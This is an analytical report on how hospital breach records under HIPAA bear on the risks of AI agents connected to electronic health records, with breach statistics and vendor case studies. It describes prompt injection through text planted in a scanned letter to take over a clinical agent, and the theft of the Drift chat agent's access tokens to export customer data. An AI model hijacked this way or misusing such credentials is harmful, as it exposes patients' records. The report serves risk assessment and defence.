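# What hospital breach records suggest about failure modes of AI agents in clinical systems

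## Hospital records, AI agents and the duty to report breaches

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to store patients' charts, orders, test results and messages. US law requires hospitals, and the outside companies that handle data for them, to report improper access to that information. The reports go back to 2009 and describe ordinary failures, such as criminals breaking into a billing company, a clerk looking up a neighbor, or a former employee's password that still works.

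Hospitals have begun to connect AI agents to the same software. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that pursues a task by choosing and calling software tools, such as a query to a patient's record. Agents are too new in hospitals to have much of a failure record. How useful past hospital breach records are for predicting agents' failures depends on how closely an agent's access resembles the access that people and vendors already have.

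### What an EHR holds and who can log in

Over 99 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US were using a certified electronic health record (EHR) system by 2024, according to *ONC*, a Healthcare Innovation article on a data brief by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology. In 2008, fewer than 10 percent had fully electronic systems.

A patient's chart in the electronic health record (EHR) contains their name, address and insurance details, along with diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and clinicians' notes on each visit. Clinicians also use the EHR to direct care, as when a doctor enters a drug order and the pharmacy acts on it. Access can therefore mean permission to read records or to change them, and a wrong change can physically harm the patient.

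Staff log in with a password and often a badge or a code from a phone. Each account has a role, such as nurse, pharmacist or billing clerk, which determines which parts of the system the user can open. Hospitals tend to give these roles broad access, because a nurse may have to cover another ward at short notice and an emergency doctor cannot know in advance which patients will arrive. Many employees can therefore open far more charts than they have patients. The main restraint is policy, along with the knowledge that an audit log records who opened each chart.

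Programs log in to hospital systems through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program rather than a person. A laboratory system, for example, uses one to file results without anyone at a keyboard. Such an account often reaches the records of every patient in the hospital, because the program's job covers every patient.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor is about to see a patient with heart failure and asks an agent to summarize the last three months of the chart.

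1. The agent's software sends the model the doctor's question, together with a list of the tools available and a description of each.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, for example "get laboratory results", a patient number and a range of dates. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it makes the actual call.
3. That program attaches an access token, a digital credential that lets software act on an account without a password each time. The token is tied to an account, to certain kinds of data and to an expiry time.
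4. The request arrives at the EHR's interface. This is commonly FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides the chart into typed pieces, such as an observation or a medication request, which a program can fetch one by one. Some developers put a connector in front of it, built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 for offering tools and data to language models. The connector turns the model's tool call into a query that the record system accepts.
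5. The interface checks the token and, if the token covers the request, returns the data.
6. The data join the text that the model is working from. The model may then call another tool, for the clinic notes or a scanned letter, and the loop runs again.
7. The model writes the summary.

In step 5, the interface checks only whether the token permits the request, not whether the doctor's question required the data. If the token covers the whole ward and the patient number in step 2 is wrong, the interface will return another patient's chart. An agent can also retrieve identifying data in step 5 that never appears in its step 7 summary (silent access).

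Step 6 creates a different vulnerability, called prompt injection. The model receives both the doctor's question and the scanned letter as text, so a sentence planted in the letter can work as an instruction. Security experts cited in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) warn that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over an agent under a physician's supervision, look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems.

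An agent's access depends largely on which account its token is tied to. The agent can act under the clinician's login, which lets it access no more than the clinician can. Or it can use a service account, which suits an agent that works through the next day's appointments overnight. SMART on FHIR, the usual method of issuing tokens for FHIR, distinguishes these cases in its permissions. A "patient" permission covers one patient's data, a "user" permission covers what the logged-in person may see, and a "system" permission covers whatever the hospital has granted the program in advance, with no person present.

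Giving an agent a clinician's login is risky because the hospital gave that role broad access on the assumption that a person would use it, and a person can open only so many charts in a shift. A service account can be narrower in one respect, such as being able only to read laboratory results, and still cover every patient. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but a hospital can also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new ones after the doctor has gone home.

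### Whom HIPAA binds, and to what

The governing law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), along with the privacy, security and breach notification rules that the federal health department has written under it. The rules cover protected health information (PHI), which is roughly any health information that someone could link to a particular person. They directly bind covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims data, and health care providers that send transactions such as insurance claims electronically. Practically every hospital is a covered entity.

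A business associate is an outside company that creates, receives, stores or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf. It must sign a contract limiting what it does with the data, and parts of HIPAA also apply to it directly. A company that runs an agent on a hospital's charts is a business associate. Consumer chatbots typically come without such a contract, in which case a resident who pastes a discharge note into one is disclosing it to an outsider.

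Most hospitals that use generative AI already get it from outside companies. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used generative AI, 85 percent had models from a third-party developer and 61 percent from the maker of their EHR, and many had both.

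HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to what the purpose needs. The exemption for treatment is narrower than people often assume, because it covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. It does not cover use inside the hospital, where the hospital must identify which categories of information each class of staff needs and restrict access to match. A hospital may give treating clinicians access to the entire chart if its written policy says they need it, and hospitals commonly do.

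The standard therefore puts little practical limit on what the agent fetches for the doctor's heart failure summary, but it meaningfully limits what an agent may fetch to check billing codes. If one agent does both jobs with the same token, it has the access that treatment justifies even when it is checking billing codes, which would justify much less.

### What counts as a reportable breach

A breach, under HIPAA, is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the privacy rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. Looking is enough; nobody has to steal anything. The rule presumes that an impermissible access is a breach unless the organization can show a low probability of compromise. Its assessment must weigh at least four factors:

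- what the information was and how easily it identifies someone
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organization has reduced the risk since

Notification is required only for "unsecured" PHI, so losing properly encrypted data does not trigger it. The rule also makes exceptions for good-faith mistakes by staff acting within their authority, accidental disclosures between authorized people in the same organization, and disclosures where the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information.

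These provisions are hard to apply to software. If an agent retrieves the wrong chart and the summary never mentions it, it is unclear whether anyone has "viewed" that chart. The good-faith exception covers workforce members and persons acting under the organization's authority, and HIPAA's definition of a person does not include programs. A hospital would presumably base its argument on the doctor who typed the question, but there may be no such doctor when an agent runs overnight on a service account.

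A covered entity must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. A breach counts as discovered when the organization knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A business associate has the same 60-day limit for telling the covered entity.

The covered entity's other duties depend on how many people the breach affects. If it affects 500 or more, the entity must also report it to the health department within those 60 days, and it must alert the news media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, publishes these larger breaches on its breach portal, a public list that also has gaps. If a breach affects fewer than 500 people, the covered entity must still notify the patients, but it can wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to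 report to the department, and OCR does not post the case on the portal.

The threshold for publishing breaches limits what outsiders can learn about AI agents. A single fault that exposes 10,000 charts becomes public within months, but an agent that opens one wrong chart on each of 300 unrelated occasions produces at most 300 small entries that the public never sees.

### How far hospitals have deployed agents

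The most quoted figures come from a 2026 survey of 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy, which the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted for the company Imprivata. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28 percent of organizations had agents in production, another 44 percent were piloting or testing them, and 21 percent planned to deploy them within a year. In the same survey, 72 percent reported that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally".

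That last number needs care. It covers AI tools of any kind, so an unapproved chatbot counts, and "occasionally" may mean once. Bettelheim's article leaves the qualifier out. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) at one point applies the figure to agents alone. (That 28 and 44 also add up to 72 is a coincidence.)

Imprivata, which paid for the survey, sells access-security products and has announced one for managing the identities of AI agents, so it stands to gain from a finding that hospitals have lost track of their agents. A survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which also sells software to hospitals, is consistent with that finding, though its numbers are smaller. It found that 40 percent of the health professionals and administrators it asked had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work, and nearly 20 percent had used one.

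Independent figures exist, but they are older or measure something else. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reports that KLAS Research, which surveys health care organizations about their software, gathered responses throughout 2025 from 3,370 people at 1,742 organizations, including insurers. Only 17 respondents specifically mentioned agentic AI, and one organization was using it, according to HIT Consultant (2025). This count includes only people who used the term, so it probably misses agents that hospitals know by a product name. The most common use respondents reported, according to KLAS Research's *Healthcare AI Update 2025*, was automating dealings with patients, such as scheduling.

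The hospital association's survey has the best sample, with 2,203 hospitals in the analysis by Richwine and colleagues, but it did not cover agents. It did cover generative AI connected to the EHR, which 61 percent of hospitals had in 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that the share was 31.5 percent a year earlier. A third of hospitals used AI to summarize charts for handovers between nurses. Such a tool is not necessarily an agent, since a fixed program can feed it the chart, but it takes in much the same data as an agent would.

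Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* offers the closest comparison with Imprivata's numbers. It describes research with The Health Management Academy, published in January 2026, in which 43 percent of senior health executives reported piloting or testing agents and 3 percent had them in live use. Microsoft sells AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate adoption. The two surveys found similar rates of piloting, but Imprivata's figure for live use, 28 percent, is about nine times higher. Part of that gap must be real growth in the months between the surveys. Part is probably due to the sample, because Imprivata's respondents came from health systems and academic medical centers, and Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in larger systems were readier to adopt generative AI than independent ones. For the typical US hospital, 28 percent therefore looks more like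 an upper limit than a middle estimate.

It could rise quickly, though, because the vendors already have hospital customers. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a chart-connected agent from Abridge, whose customers include more than 300 health systems. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the EHR maker Oracle Health has an agent for nurses that searches the record by voice, summarizes it and writes bedside observations into it.

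Controls on agents' accounts seem to lag behind. In Imprivata's survey, 37 percent of leaders said their way of giving agents identities and permissions was ad hoc or unapproved, and only 17 percent thought their existing access systems would be adequate without adaptation. Yet 86 percent were confident that they could control and govern what agents do.

### From past breaches to agents

Hospital breach records show which kinds of access fail. Hospitals are giving AI agents the same kinds of access: a vendor's connection into many hospitals at once, a clinician's login with broad access to records, and a service account that may stay active after it is no longer needed. We should therefore expect agents to fail in the same places.

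The argument's weak step is the inference from hospital breaches to AI agents, which holds if failures come mainly from the access itself, meaning how far an account reaches and how long it lasts. It holds less well for failures that come from motive, because a model can fetch forty charts too many without the curiosity that leads a clerk to look up a neighbor. The records also contain almost nothing about harmful changes, such as the altered doctors' orders that Bettelheim lists among the possible results of giving agents broad access. An agent with permission to edit orders could get one badly wrong without causing anything that HIPAA counts as a breach. Within those limits, incidents and experiments can test the inference's prediction that agents will expose data mostly through the vendors that run them, permissions wider than the task requires, and access that nobody switched off.

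## What the federal breach reports show and what they miss

Most statistics on US health data breaches come from OCR's breach portal, which offers a downloadable spreadsheet of every reported breach that affected 500 or more people. By the end of 2025 it listed about 7,400 reports. These reports are good evidence of where large amounts of patient data are exposed, but much weaker evidence of how often improper access occurs, partly because the 500-person threshold excludes about 99 percent of the breaches that organizations report.

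### What one report contains

Each row gives the name of the organization that filed the report, its state, its type (provider, health plan, clearinghouse or business associate), the number of people affected and the filing date. It also gives the type of breach, the location of the information, and whether a business associate was involved. OCR generally adds a short description once it has finished investigating.

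The organization that files the report chooses the codes. It can select only one type of breach and one main location, according to the *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* from the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department (HHS). If a criminal tricks a nurse into giving up a password, browses the EHR and then copies files from a server, the hospital could reasonably code this as "hacking/IT incident" and "network server". The row would not show that anyone had opened the EHR.

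The number of people affected is often provisional. Organizations still investigating at the 60-day deadline commonly enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder. Nine of the 66 reports filed in June 2026 contained one of these placeholders, according to the *June 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026) from The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication that tracks the portal and sells compliance training. The claims processor Change Healthcare first reported 500 people affected in July 2024. A year later its count was 192.7 million, the largest ever, according to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*.

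Each row also represents one report, and a single event can produce several. When criminals break into a vendor, every hospital that used it may file separately. The HIPAA Journal's *January 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026) found that seven of California's eight reports that month came from one incident at a vendor.

### Sixteen years of large breaches

*Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) is the most complete recent analysis. It covers 6,612 breach reports filed between October 2009 and December 2025. The breaches affected a total of 637.8 million people (someone affected by two breaches is counted twice).

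Ignatovski counted a business associate as involved if it filed the report itself or if the filer answered yes to the question about business associates. That gave 1,950 reports, or 29.5 percent. Business associates filed 993 of these and covered entities filed the other 957, so a count based only on who filed would miss almost half of them. Under this definition, a business associate had some part in each incident but was not necessarily at fault.

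The table gives Ignatovski's breakdown, in percent of reports.

| | All reports (6,612) | Business associate involved (1,950) | None involved (4,662) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of breach** | | | |
| Hacking or IT incident | 54.9 | 65.7 | 50.4 |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 22.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Theft | 15.1 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| Loss | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Improper disposal | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
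| Other or multiple | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| **Location of the information** | | | |
| Network server | 38.1 | 55.6 | 30.8 |
| Email | 22.1 | 13.5 | 25.7 |
| Paper or films | 13.1 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Laptop | 5.7 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Electronic medical record | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Desktop computer | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Other or multiple | 14.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| **100,000 or more people affected** | 9.4 | 12.4 | 8.2 |

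For agents that work inside the EHR, the most interesting row is the electronic medical record, at 4.1 percent. This is best read as the share of large breaches in which the filer considered the record system the main place the data got out. It doesn't show that the EHR is rarely where things go wrong, because servers and mailboxes hold copies of chart data, and a filer who must pick one location will often pick the server.

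The mix of breaches has also changed so much that an average over sixteen years describes neither the early period nor the present. Theft, typically of a laptop or paper files, fell from 67.8 percent of reports in 2010 to under 2 percent in 2024, while hacking rose from 4 percent to about 81 percent.

Business associates were involved in 22.1 percent of reports from 2009 to 2013, 20.9 percent from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6 percent from 2020 to 2025. Ignatovski fitted a model in which the odds of involvement rise by 8 percent a year, but the yearly figures look more like a single jump in 2020. The share rose from 23.3 percent in 2019 to 39.8 percent in 2020, then stayed between 32 and 38 percent for four years.

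The cause of the one-year jump is unclear. Hospitals were moving more of their data to vendors, so vendors would have accounted for more breaches even if their security had stayed the same, as Ignatovski points out. Organizations may also have become better at detecting breaches and naming the vendor involved. Because each affected hospital can file its own report, a few breaches at vendors with many customers could also account for a good part of the jump.

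The median breach involving a business associate was only slightly larger than the median breach without one, at 4,483 people against 3,534. The difference was greater among the largest breaches. Breaches affecting 100,000 or more people made up 12.4 percent of the reports that involved a business associate and 8.2 percent of the rest. The 67 largest breaches, 1 percent of all reports, accounted for 55.5 percent of affected people, and 43 of them involved a business associate. One vendor often holds data from many hospitals, so one break-in exposes patients from all of them. This helps explain the difference in size, and it would happen even if vendors were as secure as their customers.

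### Several hundred missing reports

The study's abstract attributes 48.8 percent of all affected people to business associates, but the correct share is 44.8 percent. The body of the paper gives that figure, and it matches the study's own totals of 285.7 million out of 637.8 million people.

The count for 2025 is a more serious problem. Ignatovski has only 178 reports for that year and attributes the low number to delays in reporting and posting. But the portal already listed 697 in January 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's *December 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report*. A month later the total was about 710, based on the 4.3 percent fall from 2024 reported in Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* (2026). A later HIPAA Journal table, reproduced by the compliance firm Compliancy Group, lists 772. The 43-day government shutdown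 in late 2025 did delay posting, since OCR posted nothing during it, but only dozens of reports have been added since January, and the study is short by almost 600.

The figures for 2024 are incomplete too. Ignatovski counts 535 reports for the whole year, but *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) found 566 in the same portal for the first ten months. A posting delay cannot explain the gap, because the reports in the higher count were already public a year earlier.

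The most likely explanation is that the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) splits the portal's records. The main page, *Cases Currently Under Investigation*, lists only cases from the past 24 months that OCR has not yet closed. All other cases go into an archive, and researchers who want both sets must download a separate file, as The HIPAA Journal explained when OCR introduced the arrangement. Ignatovski's numbers appear to come from the archive alone. They include 741 of the 746 reports OCR received in 2023, but only 535 of 742 for 2024 and 178 of 772 for 2025. This is an inference, because Ignatovski describes extracting the full dataset.

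The Change Healthcare breach supports the idea that Ignatovski's data leaves out open cases. In October 2024 the breach was listed as open, with a count of 100 million people. It cannot be in Ignatovski's data, where the standard deviation of breach sizes (a measure of how widely they vary) is 1.1 million. That one report would have raised the standard deviation to 1.2 million at the earlier count, and above 2.3 million at the later count of 192.7 million people.

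The rise in business associates' involvement remains despite about 800 missing reports. Using only 2020 to 2023, where the data are nearly complete, the share involving them is 37.0 percent, slightly above the published 36.6. The breakdown by type also changes fairly little. If four in five of the missing reports were hacking cases, as in other recent years, hacking's share over the whole period would rise from 54.9 to about 58 percent.

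The results about the number of people affected are much less reliable. Change Healthcare filed as a business associate, and adding its breach alone raises business associates' share of affected people from 44.8 to about 58 percent. Even that is only a partial correction, because Compliancy Group's table has more than 1,013 million affected people for 2009 to 2025, about 375 million more than Ignatovski's total.

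The comparison of very large breaches (12.4 against 8.2 percent) is also less reliable than it looks, because OCR probably takes longer to close big cases. In Ignatovski's data, the share of reports affecting 100,000 or more people falls from 20.2 percent in 2023 to 7.3 percent in 2025. The missing cases probably account for most of that fall. The direction of the difference is still credible because many of the largest known breaches happened at vendors, but its exact size is uncertain.

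### The count in 2026

Organizations have continued to report about two large breaches a day in 2026, with 252 reports by the end of April, 64 in May and 66 in June. Hacking accounted for 81.8 percent of the June reports. *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that business associates were involved in 43 percent of large breaches in the first half of the year, compared with an average of 20 percent from 2009 to 2017. The 43 percent figure comes from The HIPAA Journal's analysis of the portal, so it does not depend on Ignatovski's incomplete file.

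The organization that reports a breach may not be the one where it happened. In January 2026, business associates filed six of the 46 reports, but The HIPAA Journal traced 21 of the breaches to business associates.

Reported breaches affected almost 34 million people in the first half of 2026, 22.1 percent fewer than a year earlier. It is too early to treat this as an improvement, because nine of June's reports still had placeholder counts and recent totals have tended to grow. In October, the tally for a breach at the EHR vendor Oracle Health rose to nearly 20 million people, far above earlier filings (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*).

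### The 74,299 breaches that are not on the portal

OCR publishes only totals in its annual report to Congress for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people. In the latest report, which covers 2024, OCR counted 74,299 of these small breaches and 663 large breaches that occurred that year. The large-breach count is lower than the 742 reports OCR received because some of those reports concerned earlier incidents.

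Hacking made up 81 percent of the large breaches and 1 percent of the small ones. Unauthorized access or disclosure made up 16 percent of the large breaches and 94 percent of the small ones. The large breaches affected about 243 million people. The small ones affected 340,618, an average of between four and five people each.

What usually goes wrong depends on whether you count breaches or people affected. About 93 percent of the 74,962 breaches from 2024 were unauthorized access or disclosure and 2 percent were hacking, but hacking accounted for more than 99 percent of the people affected. Articles that call hacking the leading cause of health data breaches are describing the 1 percent of breaches large enough to appear on the portal.

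Filers gave the electronic medical record as the main location in 20 large breaches and 15,209 small ones. Those 15,209 breaches affected about three people each and made up 20 percent of small breaches, second only to paper at 60 percent.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights does not say how many breaches involved snooping, but it notes that many of the year's small breaches came from employees who opened the records of co-workers, relatives or friends. Others were clerical errors, such as sending test results to the wrong patient or attaching files to the wrong patient's record. Organizations also reported fixing "glitches" in software that had compiled lists of patients incorrectly. An AI agent that confuses two patients could easily make the same kinds of mistakes.

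Hardly anyone outside the organizations looks into small breaches. OCR opened investigations into every large breach from 2024 but only two of the small ones. The totals usually come out 12 to 15 months after the year ends, according to Alder, who edits The HIPAA Journal. The 2024 report was still being covered as news in June 2026.

### What the reports cannot show

Even with the small cases included, the reports cover only access that somebody discovered. They also miss some ransomware attacks, which are hard to overlook because the attackers lock a hospital's files and demand money. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) combined OCR's database with news reports, company statements and criminals' forums, and found 374 attacks between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 22.5 percent did not appear in OCR's database, and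 organizations reported another 54.3 percent late.

Some of the missing attacks may have affected fewer than 500 people or may not have counted as breaches, so the 22.5 percent figure does not measure how often organizations broke the law. But if more than a fifth of the most conspicuous incidents are missing from OCR's database, the missing share is probably higher for cases in which someone only opens a chart and closes it. OCR's investigations in 2024 found organizations that never reviewed their records of system activity, and others that reviewed them only after an incident. A hospital with either practice would be unlikely to notice an agent that fetched charts it did not need.

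Wrongful changes to records are missing for a different reason. A wrong order in the right patient's chart is not in itself a breach under HIPAA, and the portal has no category for altered information. A file attached to the wrong patient's record can appear among the small breaches because one patient may see another's information, but the reports don't count the damage to the chart.

The portal also has no field for AI. Suppose an agent opens 900 charts without a reason to. The hospital would probably code the incident as unauthorized access, with the electronic medical record as the location, and the row would look the same as one for a clerk who had done the same thing. The free-text description might mention the agent, but recent cases often don't have a description yet.

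The breach reports have no field for ransomware either, so Jiang and colleagues had to search OCR's descriptions for signs such as ransom demands and look up open cases on the web. They identified 1,090 ransomware attacks and recommended that OCR add a mandatory field. Someone could search for AI incidents the same way, but company names would not reliably identify them. For example, the largest breach reported in June 2026 was at Xsolis, which sells AI software to hospitals, but it began with an ordinary phishing email.

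Finally, the reports don't give the total number of accesses, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The 15,209 small breaches located in the record system would work out to about 15 reported breaches per million chart openings if hospital staff opened a billion charts in 2024, but only 1.5 per million if they opened ten billion. Both totals are invented, and the portal has no data that would show which is more realistic. Undiscovered breaches would raise either rate by an unknown amount.

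### What this implies for agents

The reports show that the largest losses of data occur where one organization, often a vendor, holds many hospitals' records. A company that runs AI agents for hundreds of hospitals and keeps copies of the records the agents read would be in the same position. Criminals could steal those copies by breaking into the company's servers, even if the agents worked as intended.

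The most common failures inside the record system are tiny compared with the breaches listed on the federal portal, and they seem to come largely from people using logins that work as intended. An agent acting under a clinician's login has the same opportunities to fail, so its failures should also mostly be too small to be listed there.

An AI agent whose service account can open every patient's record in a hospital could turn a mistake that would otherwise affect a few people into a large breach by repeating it overnight. The 20 large breaches located in the record system in 2024 affected about 9,200 people each, compared with three in the small ones. The number of people a misused login affects depends on how many records it can open and how many someone tries to open. In a case Minnesota reported in January 2026, a single user connected with a licensed provider improperly accessed a state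 system, and the breach affected 303,965 people.

The reports do not show how often such failures will happen. They give no rate at which agents or nurses open the wrong chart, so they do not support a comparison between the two. The share of breaches that involve vendors is rising, but this partly reflects how much data vendors now hold, so it cannot be used to forecast breaches by vendors' agents. The portal also has no category for AI, so a search that finds very few AI breaches is weak evidence that few have happened.

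Calculating a useful rate would require counting everything an agent opened and having a reviewer judge, for at least a sample, whether the task required it. A hospital could in principle get the count from its own audit log, but OCR does not ask for it.

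## Breaches at vendors and the risk from agents run by vendors

Business associates have been involved in more than a third of large health data breaches since 2020. Entries on the federal portal do not explain how one break-in reaches the patients of many hospitals, but the testimony, settlements and letters that follow a breach give more detail. In these accounts, intruders did not need to enter a hospital's network because a vendor already held the patients' data or the credentials for fetching it. A company that runs AI agents for hospitals may hold both the data and the credentials.

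### Three vendor breaches

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between health care providers, pharmacies and insurers. *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), given to the Senate Finance Committee by UnitedHealth's chief executive, describes how criminals broke in. TriZetto Provider Solutions, which does billing work for hospitals and physician practices, described its breach in a *Notice of Data Breach*. MMG Fusion sells software that providers use to communicate with patients. HHS (2026) described the company's breach when OCR announced a settlement in March.

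| | Change Healthcare | TriZetto | MMG Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | Remote-access portal, through a compromised login | Web portal for customers; method not public | Not public |
| **What the intruder reached** | Files of patient and insurance data | Insurance eligibility records, some with Social Security numbers | Contact details, birth dates and appointment times |
| **Start of intrusion** | February 12, 2024 | November 2024 | December 2020 |
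| **Time to discovery** | 9 days | 10 to 11 months | Unknown; OCR began investigating after 27 months |
| **Who discovered it** | The company, when ransomware locked its systems | The company | Unknown; a complaint alerted OCR |
| **People affected** | 192.7 million | 3.4 million | About 15 million |

Change Healthcare's remote desktop portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so criminals could get in with one compromised login. They then moved between systems, copied data and, nine days after getting in, set off ransomware.

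The breach affected so many people because so much of US health care ran through Change Healthcare. The company processed 15 billion transactions a year and had a part in one in every three patient records, according to federal figures that the Star Tribune reported. The total of 192.7 million probably counts some people twice, because variations in the spelling of names kept the company from removing every duplicate, according to TechTarget.

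UnitedHealth paid a ransom, but the ransomware group shut down without paying the affiliate who had worked with it. The affiliate still had a copy of the data. A second group then used that copy to demand more money, according to The HIPAA Journal.

The intruder at TriZetto read historical insurance eligibility reports stored in the company's system, according to The Record's *Health insurance tech provider TriZetto says more than 3 million impacted*. Providers need these reports mainly around the time of a visit, so much of what the intruder could read had probably already served its main purpose.

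Some of the patients' providers had contracts with OCHIN, an EHR software supplier that used TriZetto as a subcontractor. The breach affected around 700,000 patients of OCHIN's members, according to The HIPAA Journal's *February 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026). A clinic in that network might never have heard of TriZetto. Across industries, eight of the 20 largest US breaches reported in 2025 happened at service providers, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that most of the people affected probably had no direct relationship with the company responsible.

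The discovery times likely differ because the intruders wanted different things. Ransomware is hard to miss, so Change Healthcare learned of the break-in on the day its systems locked. At TriZetto, an intruder quietly read records for most of a year. Someone who stole an agent's credentials to read charts would behave more like the TriZetto intruder.

MMG Fusion's customers waited the longest for notice. OCR opened its investigation in March 2023, after a complaint about an unreported incident and patient data on the dark web. It found that the company had potentially failed to notify the covered entities whose patients were affected. The 2026 settlement, more than five years after the intrusion, still had to commit MMG Fusion to giving them accurate notice "to the extent possible". The company paid $10,000, less than a tenth of a cent per person, because OCR took its finances into account.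 A hospital that hires a small agent vendor should not assume that the prospect of a fine will keep the vendor careful, or that the vendor will promptly report problems.

Even vendors that give notice can take months to do so. TriZetto began telling providers on December 9, 2025, 68 days after it noticed suspicious activity. HIPAA's 60-day limit runs from discovery of the breach, which may have come somewhat later. After the Change Healthcare breach, hospitals' own 60 days did not begin until the company gave them the information they needed, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. Change Healthcare started mailing letters to patients in late July 2024, five months after the ransomware attack.

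### Breaches at companies that sell AI

Serviceaide, a California company, sells AI agents for IT support and workflow management. It also supplied IT support services to Catholic Health, a six-hospital system in Buffalo, New York. In its *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), Serviceaide confirmed that patient information in a Catholic Health database was publicly available from September 19 to November 5, 2024. The company learned of the exposure on November 15. Its letters to patients are dated May 9, 2025, almost six months later.

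An unsecured Serviceaide database exposed the data of 483,000 Catholic Health patients (HIPAA Journal, *Unsecured Serviceaide Database Exposed Data of 483,000 Catholic Health Patients*). The data may have included Social Security numbers, prescriptions, clinical information, and usernames with passwords. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone copied the data but could not rule it out.

In its letter, Serviceaide mentions no AI agent and gives the cause only as an inadvertent exposure. The company sells agents, but here it left a database open, which any IT contractor could have done. The breach is evidence about how well companies that sell agents protect data, but it would be wrong to count it as an agent failure.

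Xsolis, whose breach was the largest reported in June 2026, is a closer match because its software connects directly to hospitals' EHRs. The company serves more than 600 hospitals and insurers, according to Paubox's *Xsolis announces breach impacting 1.4 million*. Its AI helps them decide whether a patient meets the criteria for hospital care, as HealthExec's *Healthcare AI vendor suffers data breach, exposing patient records to hackers* explains.

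The phishing attack took place on January 20, 2026, and Xsolis noticed unauthorized activity two days later, according to its *Website Notice of Data Security Incident* (2026). Xsolis noticed far sooner than TriZetto did, but by then the intruder had already taken files with data on 1.4 million people. SecurityWeek's *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4 Million Individuals* reports that the public learned of the breach in early June.

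The notice describes stolen files, not requests sent through Xsolis's connections to hospitals. An intruder who finds copies of the data on a vendor's systems has little reason to use the live connection.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

The best precedent for the theft of an agent's credentials comes from outside hospitals. It involves Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites and that the sales software company Salesloft owns. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests, by giving it access tokens under OAuth, the standard that SMART on FHIR also builds on.

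According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens that customers had granted.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the intruder used those tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems. The intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and keys that would give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

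In Mandiant's account, the intruder needed only the credentials that Salesloft stored so that Drift could work, and the chat agent's language model played no part. Good security at the customer's end did not prevent the theft. *Salesloft Drift Breach*, a website that tracked the incident, lists the security companies CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks among those affected. Salesforce told HackerOne and BeyondTrust, also security companies, about the incident.

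At least one health company, Phreesia, was affected. It automates patient check-in for health care organizations and stored their requests for technical help in Salesforce. Some of those requests included patient details. Phreesia's *Notice of Data Breach* confirms that the intruder had access to these requests on August 17 and that Phreesia found out on August 25. The intruder did not reach medical charts. A patient's data could therefore be exposed because a clinic had asked its check-in vendor for help and the vendor had connected a sales chatbot to the system where it kept the request.

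None of the 27 companies on the tracking site is a hospital. This is weak evidence that hospitals escaped, since the site names only a small fraction of the 700.

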